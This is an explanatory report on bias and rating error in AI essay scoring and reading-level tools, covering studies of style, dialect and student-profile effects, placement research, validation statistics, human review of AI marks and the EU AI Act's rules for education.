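Comparisons between groups can't easily separate the quality of the writing from its style, so some researchers change the style themselves. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions in maths, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer with grammar errors, informal language, or phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models scored all the versions from 1 to 10 after being explicitly told to ignore grammar, style and non-standard English. The table shows the average number of points the essays lost.

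| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In maths and programming, only one of the 12 comparisons showed a significant loss, of 0.4 points. A model can check that x = 4 is right however the student explains it, whereas an essay has no such answer to check. But the study had only 20 essay questions, and the researchers wrote the answers and judged that the content hadn't changed. Rewriting an essay in a casual style can also make its argument vaguer, so a lower score may be partly fair. The study is good evidence that telling a model to ignore style isn't enough to keep style from affecting essay scores, but weaker evidence of how many points real students lose.

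There seem to be no large studies of how dialect affects essay scoring, only related evidence. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score a language model's replies during its training. The reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in African American English than in mainstream English, and often preferred the mainstream versions. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six models tested favoured standard English continuations even when the preceding text was in African American English. Neither study had a model mark student essays, but a grader with the same preferences could easily mistake a feature of the dialect for an error.

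In the best-known study of racial bias, Educational Testing Service had GPT-4o score about 13,000 argumentative essays on a scale from 1 to 6. According to The Hechinger Report, US students wrote the essays between 2015 and 2019, and neither the human raters nor the model was given the students' race. GPT-4o gave Asian American students lower scores than the human raters did. Their essays still had the highest average score of any group, according to a FutureEd article.

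The same article reports that GPT-4o gave far fewer top marks than the human raters did. This suggests an explanation that doesn't require the model to detect race. A program that marks strong essays too low will, on average, lower scores most for the group with the most strong essays. Comparing Asian American students with others whose essays received the same human score would largely remove this effect. Developers could make that comparison for newer models using a public collection of about 24,000 essays, described in The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*. The collection includes human scores and each student's race, gender, economic disadvantage and English-learner status.

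### What the model knows about the student

All the biases described so far come from the student's writing, so removing the student's name wouldn't prevent them. Researchers test for these biases by changing the style of the writing while keeping its content the same, as Jadhav and colleagues did. A model can also respond to what it has been told about the student. To test for this, researchers give the model the same work with different descriptions of the student.

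*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review, describes an early example in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave lower essay scores when the prompt said that the student, an imaginary eighth grader, came from a low-income background or attended an under-performing public school. That model is long out of date, but many learning programs now store student profiles that they could add to a prompt.

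In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of bias in explanations. They wrote profiles of 100 fictional Indian and 100 fictional American university students and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-OSS 20B. The Indian profiles included caste, income, disability, type of college and whether the student's schooling had been in English or in Hindi or a regional language. The American profiles included race instead of caste. No profile included how well the student was doing. In one task, the model chose among explanations at five levels of difficulty. In the other, it wrote an explanation, and the researchers averaged three readability formulas to measure the reading level.

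Students' income had a significant effect on the complexity of explanations in all four models. For entrance-exam questions in maths and science, GPT-4o mini wrote at grade 11.1 for high-income Indian students and 10.7 for low-income ones, compared with 11.2 and 10.6 for American students. Students schooled in Hindi or a regional language also got simpler explanations than those schooled in English, although this difference was not significant for GPT-4o. Disability had one of the larger effects. GPT-4o mini wrote at grade 11.3 for American students without a disability and 10.6 for those with one. However, GPT-OSS 20B gave more complex explanations to Indian students with disabilities than to those without.

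Caste and race mostly had no significant effect once the researchers corrected for the large number of comparisons, though GPT-4o and Qwen showed some differences between racial groups. A single characteristic usually changed the reading level by less than one grade. The gap was much larger when several were combined, reaching 2.55 grades between the most privileged and the most disadvantaged combinations.

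A lower reading level isn't necessarily worse. Students who went to school in Hindi may well prefer simpler English, and the formulas don't measure the quality of an explanation. In the most extreme example that Gupta and colleagues print, a privileged student got an explanation of an electrical circuit at grade 18.7, and a poor, rural student with a disability got one at 8.4. Both explanations wrongly subtracted the lamp's voltage from the supply's to find the capacitor's. But the simpler one had so many basic definitions that it reached the length limit before finishing the calculation.

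The models were at fault because they had no evidence that either student needed simpler material. At the start of the privileged student's explanation, the model assumed a solid understanding of physics because of the student's college. Gupta and colleagues used invented profiles and measured only the explanations, so they can't say whether real students would learn less from the simpler ones.

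## How rating errors become misplacement, and what misplacement does

A wrong rating affects a student only when a teacher or a program acts on it. Most tests of automated ratings report a correlation, which gives little idea of how often acting on the ratings will give a student the wrong passage.

### From a correlation to a wrong passage

The mixture of a language model and a formula that Grossman and Chen tested had a correlation of 0.735 with teachers' scores for the CLEAR excerpts. Imagine that a school gets ratings of the same quality for its own library, and that the true levels of its passages have a standard deviation of 3 grades. The 3 grades are an assumption, because the CLEAR scores have no grade scale, but a library spread evenly over grades 1 to 10 would vary by about that much. Assume too that somebody has converted the scores into grades correctly, so that the passages rated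 grade 5 really do average grade 5. The typical error is then

3 × √(1 − 0.735²) = 3 × 0.678, or about 2 grades

If the errors follow a bell curve, about 62% of the ratings miss by more than one grade. Even a much better program would miss often:

| Correlation with true level | Typical error | Off by more than one grade | Off by more than two grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.735 | 2.0 grades | 62% | 33% |
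| 0.90 | 1.3 grades | 44% | 13% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 grades | 29% | 3% |

Of 100 passages that the first program rates grade 5, about 38 would be between grades 4 and 6, 31 would be easier, and 31 would be harder. The teacher looking for one ecosystem passage cannot tell which of these three groups the program's selection belongs to.

These figures may somewhat overstate the error, because the teachers' scores are noisy too. If the reliability of those scores is about 0.77, as estimated from the split-half comparison, the typical error falls to about 1.6 grades and the share of ratings off by more than one grade falls to 54%. But the ratings could easily match students' results less well than they match teachers' opinions.

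A library with less variety wouldn't necessarily have smaller errors. The formula gives a smaller error when passages are more alike, but the correlation also tends to fall, as it did when Cunningham and colleagues looked at readability formulas within a single band of grades.

### Errors in the student's level

A student's level can be wrong too, and the Rasch model shows how the two errors combine. Practice software that aims for the same 75% success rate as the Lexile scale selects items rated about 1.1 units below the student's ability. If the question about the pond without frogs is one unit harder than its rating, the real gap is only 0.1, and the student's chance of answering correctly is about 52%. One unit was the typical error for the physician assistant questions that Xiong and colleagues studied, and language models often rate hard questions as easy.

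An error in the student's level has the same effect on the gap:

actual gap = intended gap − overestimate of ability − underestimate of difficulty

The table gives the student's real chance of success when the software expects 75%.

| Student's ability | Item rated one unit too easy | Item rated correctly | Item rated one unit too hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated one unit too high | 29% | 52% | 75% |
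| Rated correctly | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Rated one unit too low | 75% | 89% | 96% |

When a student's ability and an item's difficulty are rated on a shared scale, equal errors in the same direction cancel. But if the software overestimates the student's ability and underestimates the item's difficulty, the errors add up, and a student who should have got three questions in four right can get fewer than one in three.

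When the two errors are unrelated, the larger one accounts for most of the combined error. If the reading test is typically off by one grade and the passage rating by 2.03, the combined error is √(1² + 2.03²), or about 2.3 grades. Adding the test error to the rating error raises the share of passages more than one grade away from the intended match only from 62% to 66%. For a single passage, the teacher would therefore gain far more from better text ratings than from a better reading test.

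Over a school year, independent errors in the passage ratings mostly average out. A student who reads 100 passages gets some that are too hard and others that are too easy, but their average difficulty is off by only about 0.2 grade. If the reading test placed the student one grade too low in September, however, and nobody changes the level, all 100 passages are aimed one grade too low. Bias in the passage ratings doesn't average out either. A program that rates every science passage one grade too hard will give its users science passages that are too easy all year, no matter how much they read.

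### When results change the student's level

Adaptive programs don't usually leave the level alone for a year. They adjust it after each answer, which can correct a mistake but can also turn an error in the material into an error about the student. A simple rule for doing this is

new level = old level + 0.4 × (result − expected chance)

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The 0.4 is an invented value that controls how fast the level moves.

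If the program has a student's level right but every item is one unit harder than its rating, the student at first answers 52% of items correctly instead of the predicted 75%, and the estimated level drops by an average of 0.4 × 0.23, or about 0.09, per item. The estimate is roughly 0.6 units too low after 10 items and roughly 0.8 after 20, and it settles at one unit too low. By then the program is choosing items that it rates one unit easier than before, and the student is getting 75% of them right.

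Within the program, the student still gets suitable questions, and a vendor who checks the program's predictions will find them accurate. But the student's level is wrong, and it causes trouble when someone uses it elsewhere. A teacher might use it to form reading groups. Another program, with correctly rated items, might import it and give the student questions that are too easy, with an 89% chance of success on each.

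That second program would soon raise the level again, because the student would do better than expected. A program can correct an error in the level as long as the student keeps getting chances to show their actual level. A reading group takes away some of those chances, because its members can answer every question about a grade 3 passage correctly without giving much evidence of how they would do on a grade 5 one.

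A rating that is too low can also gradually become accurate, because the student learns less from easy material. Reading researchers disagree about how often this happens.

### Whether matched texts help

Teachers have matched students to texts for generations. In a 2018 Thomas B. Fordham Institute survey cited by The Hechinger Report, 62% of upper elementary teachers and more than half of middle school teachers said they taught at students' reading level rather than grade level. The best-known opponent of this practice is Timothy Shanahan, the reading researcher who had ChatGPT rewrite *Little House on the Prairie*. He made the case against leveled reading in his 2025 book *Leveled Reading, Leveled Lives* and defended his position in *The Right Reading Level—or the Right Reading Challenge?*, an August 2026 exchange with Louise Baigelman, founder of the literacy organisation Storyshares (Baigelman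 and Shanahan, 2026).

Shanahan concedes that students learn to read from matched books, but objects that they don't learn enough. A fifth-grader taught with third-grade books rarely encounters the sentences, vocabulary and ideas found in fifth-grade books. That would be acceptable if the easier books helped the student catch up faster, but Shanahan says studies have found that they don't. Shanahan also thinks that neither texts nor students can be measured precisely enough for close matching, since a text suited to grade 3 may also suit grades 2, 4 and 5.

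The last point is an argument for better ratings, but the rest of the case would hold even if the ratings were perfect. In the May 2026 essay on AI, Shanahan accepts that levelling tools will improve but says they will still "always miss the point" when the aim is to teach reading. Students need to practise on the features that make a text hard.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than some of Shanahan's wording suggests. In the essay, Shanahan writes that research has "overwhelmingly rejected" matching. In the exchange with Baigelman, Shanahan says more cautiously that students from second grade up make "equivalent or better" gains with texts above their supposed level. Equivalent gains would mean that all the testing and sorting is a waste of time, but not that matching holds students back.

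Other readers of the book draw similar distinctions. The Hechinger Report finds Shanahan most persuasive on the lack of strong experimental evidence that matching raises achievement. It also mentions a 2024 analysis in which the most effective schools kept instruction at grade level, though these schools probably differ from others in many ways. A review of the book, *A simple powerful message about reading*, agrees that matching doesn't bring the promised benefit, but calls the research sparser than one would expect.

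Some of the studies are small, and not all of them test the choice that software makes. *Effect of difficulty levels on second-grade delayed readers using dyad reading* (Morgan, 2000) tested how far above their level weak readers should go when they read with a partner. The study randomly assigned 51 second-graders to three groups of about 17. With groups that small, the difference between two of them would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant. A child who can manage a hard book with someone reading alongside also may not manage it alone on a tablet.

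*The Effects of Text Difficulty on Second Graders' Fluency Development* compared two groups that did the same repeated reading exercises. One read ordinary literature from the school's reading programme, and the other read science and social studies texts written to contain few rare, long words. Both groups improved more than a control group. The control group used the same literature programme as the first group, so the first group's advantage over it presumably came from the exercises, not the level of the texts. How students read a text may matter at least as much as which text they are given.

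Results can also differ from child to child. *The Role of Text Difficulty in Small-Group Reading for Bilingual Students* had small groups read and discuss both matched and difficult books. Half the students read the matched books more fluently, and the other half read both about equally well. Difficulty didn't affect how much they could retell, except for one student on 3 of 12 days. One group engaged more with the ideas in difficult books and with the pictures in matched ones, while the other group made more inferences about the matched books. The study measured how the students coped with the books at the time, so it can't show which books taught them more.

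### Beginners and struggling readers

The case for easier texts is strongest for children who are still learning to decode, or turn letters into sounds, and Shanahan makes an exception for them. He discusses a study by Heidi Anne Mesmer in which two groups of first-graders had phonics lessons but only one also read decodable texts. After 14 days, that group read decodable texts more accurately and was more likely to use what it had learned about letters and sounds. This shows the value of practising on suitable texts, but not that harder texts would have been worse. Shanahan also cites a study by Alia Pugh and colleagues in which students who read both decodable and other texts improved more at decoding than those who read only decodable ones.

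A general reading level may not show whether a text suits a beginner. *The (Mis)Match between Texts and Students* describes a group of beginning readers, 40% of whom could not read even the earliest-level texts with high accuracy. It also cites a 2005 analysis by Cunningham and colleagues, who found that the words in levelled texts did not get steadily harder as the levels rose. A school could match these children to texts perfectly by level and still give them words they could not sound out.

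Baigelman's main objection is that many older students are beginning readers too. The example is a ninth-grade class of 30 in the Bronx that is about to study *Brave New World*. About nine of the students are still working on phonics and decoding, and another eleven read below a seventh-grade level. A relatively new teacher can't give all of them the support that Shanahan recommends. Baigelman asks when these students would actually read if the novel were their only text.

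Baigelman also points to research by Educational Testing Service on a "decoding threshold", below which decoding takes so much of students' attention that they can't follow the text. According to Shanahan, students below the threshold made no reading gains during middle and high school, but they all came from one school district that wasn't typical of the country. They also struggled with long words and unusual spellings such as "whistle", not with basic phonics. Books for young children contain few such words, so reading only those books gives students little practice with them. Both arguments are reasonable. The research suggests that a hard text alone won't help these students much, but it didn't test whether an easy one would.

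The two writers agree on more than the title of their exchange suggests. Both want whole-class teaching to use grade-level texts, and both would give decodable texts to a student of any age who lacks basic decoding. Shanahan recommends a mix of grade-level and somewhat easier texts. They disagree mostly about how many older students need beginners' texts and what the others should read for practice.

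Suppose a fifth-grader reads at a grade 3 level but has no trouble decoding. A program that matches texts to readers' levels and rates every text correctly will choose a grade 3 passage on ecosystems. If it mistakes a grade 5 passage for a grade 3 one, the student gets the harder passage and is misplaced. But if Shanahan is right, and a teacher is there to help, the student may learn more about reading from the harder passage than from the correctly matched one.

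The best rule also depends on the purpose of the lesson, which doesn't change a passage's rating. If the teacher mainly wants the class to understand food webs before tomorrow's experiment, an easier passage that keeps the key terms could be the better choice, even for a student who would learn more about reading from a harder one.

### What college placement tests did

The best measurements of harm come from US community colleges, which admit almost anyone and use placement tests to decide who must first take remedial courses. These courses cost money but don't count towards a degree. In *Improving the Targeting of Treatment*, Scott-Clayton, Crosta and Belfield (2012) looked for two kinds of severe misplacement in two large college systems. Some students had to take a remedial course although they would probably have earned a B or better in the college-level one. Others went straight into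 a college-level course they would probably fail.

About one in four students who took the maths test, and one in three who took the English test, were severely misplaced. Students were much more often sent to remedial classes they didn't need than to courses that were too hard for them. In one large urban system, nearly a quarter of the students sent to remedial maths and over a third of those sent to remedial English probably didn't need to be there.

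Nobody can observe how a student in a remedial course would have done in the college-level one, so these figures are predictions. Scott-Clayton and colleagues based them on the grades of students who had gone straight into college-level courses, then extended the pattern to students with lower test scores. The overall error rates were similar when the researchers left out the lowest scorers, for whom the predictions were least certain.

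The tests misplaced students partly because they were short and noisy. A student's algebra score could rest on as few as eight questions, and the urban system's cut-off score of 30 could not be reliably distinguished from 15, the lowest possible score. High school records predicted college grades better. Using them instead of the tests would have prevented 4 to 8 severe misplacements per 100 students in most of the comparisons, without sending more students to remedial courses. But in the urban system, the change would also have cut black students' share of places in college-level English from 31% to 15%.

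Two later experiments tested what happens when colleges place students using more than a test score. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment* (Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan, 2023) followed 12,796 students at seven colleges in New York State for nine terms. The colleges randomly assigned students to placement by the usual test or by an algorithm that combined test scores with high school grades and other information. Because the researchers knew where each student would have gone under both systems, they could take the students on whom the systems disagreed and compare those placed by the algorithm with those placed by the test.

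| Effect of the algorithm | Subject | Took the college-level course: placed by test | Took the college-level course: placed by algorithm | Change in share who passed with at least a C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved students up | Maths | 54% | 69% | +8 points |
| Moved students up | English | 64% | 78% | +7 points |
| Moved students down | Maths | 78% | 62% | −5 points |
| Moved students down | English | 83% | 71% | −7 points |

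Students whom the algorithm moved up from a remedial course to a college-level one did better, and students whom it moved down did worse. These effects lasted more than four years. Averaged across all students, the effects were small or absent, largely because many students would have had the same placement either way.

*College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment* (Litschwartz, Cullinan and Hill, 2024) combined this experiment with one in Minnesota and Wisconsin, for a total of 29,999 students at 12 colleges. Students who moved up earned 2.0 more credits on average. They were also 1.5 percentage points more likely to get a degree or transfer to a four-year college, but that difference was not statistically significant.

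The new systems predicted more accurately than the tests which students would pass, but Litschwartz and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from letting more students into college-level courses. Access to those courses helped even students with relatively low high school grades. The students whom the New York algorithm moved down, because it rated them less likely to pass, did worse despite getting extra preparation. If better predictions had caused the improvement, these students should have benefited too.

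This is the clearest evidence that a correct rating can support a poor placement rule. The algorithm estimated each student's chance of passing the college-level course, and the colleges sent students below a cut-off to a remedial course. But the rule should have compared that estimate with the student's chance of eventually passing after taking the remedial course first. In an invented example, a student has a 45% chance of passing directly, and the cut-off is 50%. If only 38% of such students pass by the remedial route, because many drop out, remedial placement lowers the student's chance of passing by 7 percentage points, even though the 45% estimate was correct. A program makes the same mistake if it picks easy passages because the student would understand only half of a hard one, without comparing how much the student would learn from each.

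### How far the college results apply

These effects may not be as large in a fifth-grade classroom. Much of the harm in New York came from students never taking the college-level course. Only 62% of those moved down in maths had taken it after nine terms, compared with 78% of similar students allowed in directly. A fifth-grader given a dull passage stays in the class. Remedial courses also take at least a term and cost tuition, whereas a passage takes part of a lesson.

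Placement probably matters less where students take a support course alongside the college-level course instead of before it. Texas and at least 28 other states had moved to this system by 2025. MDRC's *Placement Matters* (2026) reports an experiment at two Texas colleges in which using several measures instead of one test raised the share of students who completed college-level maths in their first term by 1.9 percentage points and had no clear effect in English. These figures cover only one term and seem to be averages over all students, so they aren't directly comparable with the 7 and 8 points for students who moved up in New York.

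An easier placement isn't automatically the safe choice, and this does seem to apply beyond the New York experiment. Starting students low led to measurably worse results there, though a teacher or developer who is unsure of a student's level may be tempted to do it, assuming that the worst outcome is a little boredom. The result agrees with Shanahan's argument about reading but can't confirm it, because the students were adults and the courses were remedial maths and English.

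Neither these studies nor the tests of language models' ratings described so far followed students whom a language model had misplaced. The tests measured how often the ratings were wrong, not how much students lost as a result, which still has to be inferred from older systems.

### Wrong passages and wrong courses

Assigning a passage at the wrong level is usually easy to correct. If a text about ecosystems is too hard, the student gets stuck, and the teacher notices and either finds another text or explains the difficult parts. Each error therefore does little harm, though such errors may be common.

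The colleges made their errors much harder to undo. According to Litschwartz and colleagues, students placed in a remedial course had to finish it before they could register for the college-level one, unless they won a special appeal. In the urban system that Scott-Clayton and colleagues studied, students couldn't retake the test until they had completed the remedial work, so a student with an unlucky score on eight algebra questions had no quick way to improve it.

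Such errors affect fewer students, because a cut-off matters only to those near it. In the combined experiments, the two placement systems gave the same placement to 81% of the students in maths and 68% in English. An error in a passage rating, by contrast, nearly always changes what somebody reads, but only slightly and once. A developer who reports one error rate for both kinds of decision hides this difference.

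A wrong reading group is harder to correct than a wrong passage but easier to correct than a wrong course. A teacher can move a student to another group during the year, but someone first has to notice that the student is in the wrong one. That is more likely when the work is too hard, because wrong answers attract attention. A student whose questions are all one unit too easy gets 89% of them right and seems to be doing well. The group can also determine most of what a child reads. Shanahan says that even where a programme includes a grade-level text for everyone, teachers in most classes read it aloud, and the books students read themselves are the levelled ones.

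Someone who works closely with a student can see when a decision was a mistake and quickly reverse it, as Shuller did with AI-written summaries of *All Quiet on the Western Front*. When the summaries didn't help a student with dyslexia and ADHD, Shuller went back to the novel. Together they reread passages, worked on vocabulary, mapped the sequence of events and discussed the characters, and the student began to join class discussions. Shuller also provided a lot of individual teaching, so the improvement wasn't due to the full text alone.

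A program can't detect a student's lack of interest, and its records may contain only a high score on easy questions. Shanahan's preferred mix of easier and harder texts would help here even if the argument about learning is wrong, because a student who regularly gets a grade-level passage can show that the program's rating is too low.

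## Validation, human review and law

A school cannot tell from the published tests how well a program will rate the texts in the school's library, because those tests used other texts, other students and often older models. To find out, the school or the program's developer has to run a validation study, which compares the program's ratings with reference ratings for the school's own texts and students.

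### Testing the ratings before use

A validation study starts from the decision that the ratings will inform. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main professional guidelines for US test makers, treat validity as a property of a particular use of test scores, not of the test itself. Ratings that are good enough for choosing a single passage about ecosystems may not be good enough for assigning a student to a reading group, where a mistake affects the student for longer. The school also has to decide what counts as a mistake. When choosing a passage, a mistake might be any text more than one grade away from the level the teacher asked for.

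The sample should come from the material the program will rate, with enough texts to report results separately for each subject and grade. Small samples give imprecise error rates. If 20 of 100 passages are more than one grade off, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 29%. For 5 of 25 science passages, the range is about 7% to 41%. Even if none of 30 passages is that far off, the true rate could be nearly 10%.

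The reference ratings can come from teachers or students, depending on the decision. Two teachers should rate each passage independently, before either sees the program's rating. If students provide the ratings, they should include the English learners and weak readers who will use the program.

The school can then calculate the signed error and the share of misplacements for each part of the sample. This invented result for 120 passages shows why one overall figure isn't enough:

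| Passages | Signed error, in grades | More than one grade off |
|---|---|---|
| Science, grades 3–5 | +1.1 | 16 of 30 |
| Science, grades 6–8 | −0.2 | 7 of 30 |
| Stories, grades 3–5 | 0.0 | 6 of 30 |
| Stories, grades 6–8 | −0.9 | 14 of 30 |
| *All passages* | 0.0 | 43 of 120 |

A vendor who reported only the signed error in the last row could truthfully claim that the ratings were neither too high nor too low on average. The errors also need to be broken down by student group, comparing students who performed equally well.

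The school should set its limits before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the program achieves. Strict limits may rule out every program. For example, allowing no more than 15% of passages to be over one grade off requires a correlation of about 0.97 between the ratings and the true levels, if the library varies as much as the earlier calculation assumed. No language model in the tests of reading-level ratings came close to that correlation. The school could still use the program to draw up a shortlist for a teacher to choose from. It should also test its current method the same way, because a program that is wrong a third of the time may be better than a formula that is wrong half the time.

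A new test is needed whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of material changes. Repeating the test takes little extra work because the school can reuse the reference ratings. But if a developer keeps adjusting the prompt until it does well on the same 120 passages, the results will look better than they would on new ones, so the school should keep some passages from the developer.

### Correcting a constant bias with one class

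Developers need a lot of student data to measure the difficulty of every question, but far less to find out that their ratings are too low on average. Suppose a practice app has rated 500 questions about ponds and food webs, and its ratings are on average one Rasch unit too low. The errors on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.8. A teacher picks 20 of the questions at random and gives them to a class of 30 students, whose abilities the teacher knows from an established test on the same scale.

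With thirty answers, the measured difficulty of one question has a standard error of about 0.37 units. The average gap between measured and rated difficulty over all 20 questions is more precise:

standard error = √((0.8² + 0.37²) / 20), or about 0.2

The teacher can add this average gap to all 500 ratings, including the 480 for questions that nobody has tried. The typical error then falls from √(1² + 0.8²), or about 1.28 units, to √(0.2² + 0.8²), or about 0.82. When the app predicts that a student has a 75% chance of answering a typical question correctly, the real chance is 52% before the correction and probably between 71% and 79% after it.

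The correction replaces the true bias with the error in estimating it, so it helps only when the bias is larger than that error. With four test questions, the standard error would be about 0.44, and correcting a bias of 0.2 would usually make the ratings worse. The teacher also needs to get the students' abilities from a separate source, because otherwise a low score on the 20 questions could mean either that the questions are hard or that the class is weak.

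A single correction doesn't work well when the bias differs between topics. If the app rates food-web questions 1.6 units too easy and pond questions 0.4 too easy, adding 1.0 to every rating leaves food-web questions 0.6 too easy and makes pond questions 0.6 too hard. Separate corrections based on ten questions per topic would still be worth making, despite a standard error of about 0.28 each.

### The Learning Commons evaluator

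Instead of building their own checks, developers can use the *Grade Level Appropriateness* evaluator from Learning Commons, which Eduaide has added to its planning tool. It uses Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to rate an informational text against a rubric by the non-profit Student Achievement Partners. The rating depends on the text's structure, language and purpose, the knowledge it requires, what students in each grade probably already know, and the text's word count and Flesch-Kincaid grade. The evaluator returns a grade band for independent reading and the reasons for choosing it. It also returns a second band for students who could read the text with help, and describes that help, such as teaching some of the words beforehand.

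The second band is useful because it separates passages for reading alone from those for reading with a teacher. The Flesch-Kincaid grade is a more questionable input because splitting sentences lowers the grade.

Learning Commons validated the evaluator at temperature 1 and warns that other models or settings "may have lower accuracy". It gives no accuracy figure for the recommended settings, so developers have no published baseline to compare against. The release history lists a first release in September 2025 and minor prompt changes in August 2026. It doesn't mention a change of model, although Gemini 3.6 Flash seems to be newer than the first release.

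The expert labels behind the evaluator cover much less than the evaluator does. Learning Commons built its dataset from CLEAR corpus excerpts that the Flesch-Kincaid formula placed at roughly grades 3 and 4. Literacy specialists agreed on scores for about 80 examples per grade, which Learning Commons used to test and select teachers with at least two years' experience in that grade. The teachers labelled more than 200 rows as slightly, moderately, very or exceedingly complex. A statistical method combined their labels, giving more weight to the more reliable teachers.

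These labels describe only vocabulary and sentence structure, and only for third- and fourth-graders. The evaluator assigns bands from kindergarten to grade 12, so the labels can't show whether it rates a ninth-grade text correctly. Choosing the texts by formula also leaves out some of the formula's worst mistakes, such as easy passages that it places at grade 8. The teachers also saw notes, written by a language model, on what students of that age probably know. If those notes were wrong, the teachers and the evaluator could easily make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like accuracy.

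Better labels would still leave the main question open, since no students read the texts and answered questions about them. The labels also do not show whether the suggested help makes a text suitable for the second band. A developer could test both by giving the same passages to students in neighbouring grades, half of them with the help and half without.

Learning Commons' *Introduction* to its evaluators warns against using their output for grading, assessment or placement without human review. That advice is sensible only if the reviewers notice mistakes.

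### Whether reviewers correct the machine

The best test of whether teachers correct wrong suggested marks involved 1,339 teachers in Greece. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave each teacher a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and asked for a revised mark. The suggestion was always wrong. According to Silicon Canals, a technology news site, some teachers saw work with four of five answers correct, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told either that the 5 came from a colleague or that it came from an AI system.

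Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) reports that when teachers revised a mark that was too harsh, their new mark was 22% further from the fair one if they thought the original came from AI rather than a colleague. For example, if they left a colleague's harsh mark one point too low, they would leave the AI's about 1.2 points too low. When the mark was too generous, they corrected it equally well whether they thought it came from AI or a colleague. The extra deference to AI therefore appeared only with harsh marks, where it hurts students. This is a narrower result than the title of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* suggests.

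These teachers could find the right mark by counting correct answers. A teacher reviewing a passage's grade 5 rating can't check it that way and might defer to it more, though this experiment can't show whether that happens.

Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a January 2026 working paper by England's exams regulator, calls the same risk anchoring, the influence of a number that somebody has already seen. Its remedy, quoted by Wonkhe, is for the person and the machine to mark in parallel. For reading levels, teachers could simply write down their own grade for a passage before the program shows its rating. But the paper also points out that a person who properly reviews every piece of work saves no time. Schools will therefore probably review only a sample.

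The eAA, an association for the digital assessment industry, describes a system that sends answers to human markers when the program's confidence is low. This makes good use of the markers' time if low confidence indicates mistakes, which it often didn't in the tests described earlier. Markers should also check a random sample of answers, because otherwise they would miss the mistakes the program makes with high confidence.

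### The Massachusetts essays

People may not notice a scoring problem even when a random sample contains many mistakes. In 2025, automated scoring gave wrong scores to roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays on the Massachusetts state tests, the MCAS. According to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some students' scores didn't fit their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, rescored three of the essays. Two of the original scores were off by one and two points, and the third essay had received 0 out of 7 when it deserved a 6.

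The state education department blamed a temporary technical issue, and the testing contractor, Cognia, had the affected essays rescored. The department said the issue affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. That figure is hard to reconcile with the department's own total, which averages nearly ten essays per district.

Human scorers were already checking some of the software's scores. Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* explains that software gives the first score to essays in grades 3 to 8 and that people also score 10% of them. In grade 10, every essay gets one automated and one human score. If people checked a random 10% of all the essays, they would have read about 140 of those with faulty scores.

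It isn't clear why this didn't reveal the problem, but the faulty essays may have been too small a share of the sample. They would have made up about 140 of the roughly 75,000 essays that people checked, or 0.19%. Human and automated scores often differ by a point anyway, so 140 extra disagreements would hardly change the average. Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% may not be enough. Checking 20% would have included about 280 faulty essays, but they would still have been 0.19% of the sample. Following up every very large gap, such as a 0 against a 6, would probably have helped more.

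The state sends preliminary results to districts and gives them time to report problems. This safeguard worked, because the teacher could compare the essays with the scores before the results became final. The department had resolved the issue by early August, before families usually get their reports in the fall. Reading programs rarely have a similar safeguard. A teacher sees the passage the program chose, but often not the ratings behind the choice or the passages it rejected.

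### Appeals

An appeal can correct an error only if somebody suspects one. A student who gets a harsh mark may complain, but one who spends the year on passages that are too easy probably won't know a rating was involved.

Schools can appeal too. The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* reports that the Arlington school district in Texas asked for human rescoring of machine-scored tests. In December 2025, 38 of its campuses received higher scores, and some schools' state ratings rose from F to D. This shows that machine scoring can affect a school's rating, but not that machine scores are generally too low, since districts have little reason to challenge scores that are too high.

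In England, students can challenge an exam mark and ask for a second human review. Sir Ian Bauckham, the head of Ofqual, told MPs that this would be "complex and difficult" to administer if AI had been the main marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). *AI and exam marking*, from AQA, one of the largest exam boards, asks whether the reviewer should then be a person, another AI system or both. A second AI system alone seems a poor choice because different models tend to make the same errors.

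University students in England and Wales normally can't appeal against academic judgement, meaning an expert's opinion of what their work deserves. Wonkhe argues that this rule protects a mark only if an expert formed an opinion of the work, so universities may lose the protection if staff just approve a program's mark. The body that hears student complaints has considered a case in which a student alleged that AI wrote their dissertation feedback, and it accepted the marker's account of how they had marked the work. A marker who had only approved a program's mark would have a weaker account. LSE's *AI assisted marking and feedback* (2025) avoids most of this difficulty by having staff read and assess the work themselves, except in specific circumstances, and tell students when and how they use AI.

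For an appeal to be useful, a reading program would need to record the passage, its rating, the student's estimated level, the model version and the name of anyone who approved the choice. Without the model version, nobody can rerun the rating to find out what went wrong.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act puts its main duties on what it calls high-risk uses of AI. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), these duties include risk management, data governance, human oversight and registration in an EU database. Four uses in education count as high-risk:

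- deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions and programmes
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing the level of education that a person will receive or be able to access
- detecting cheating in tests.

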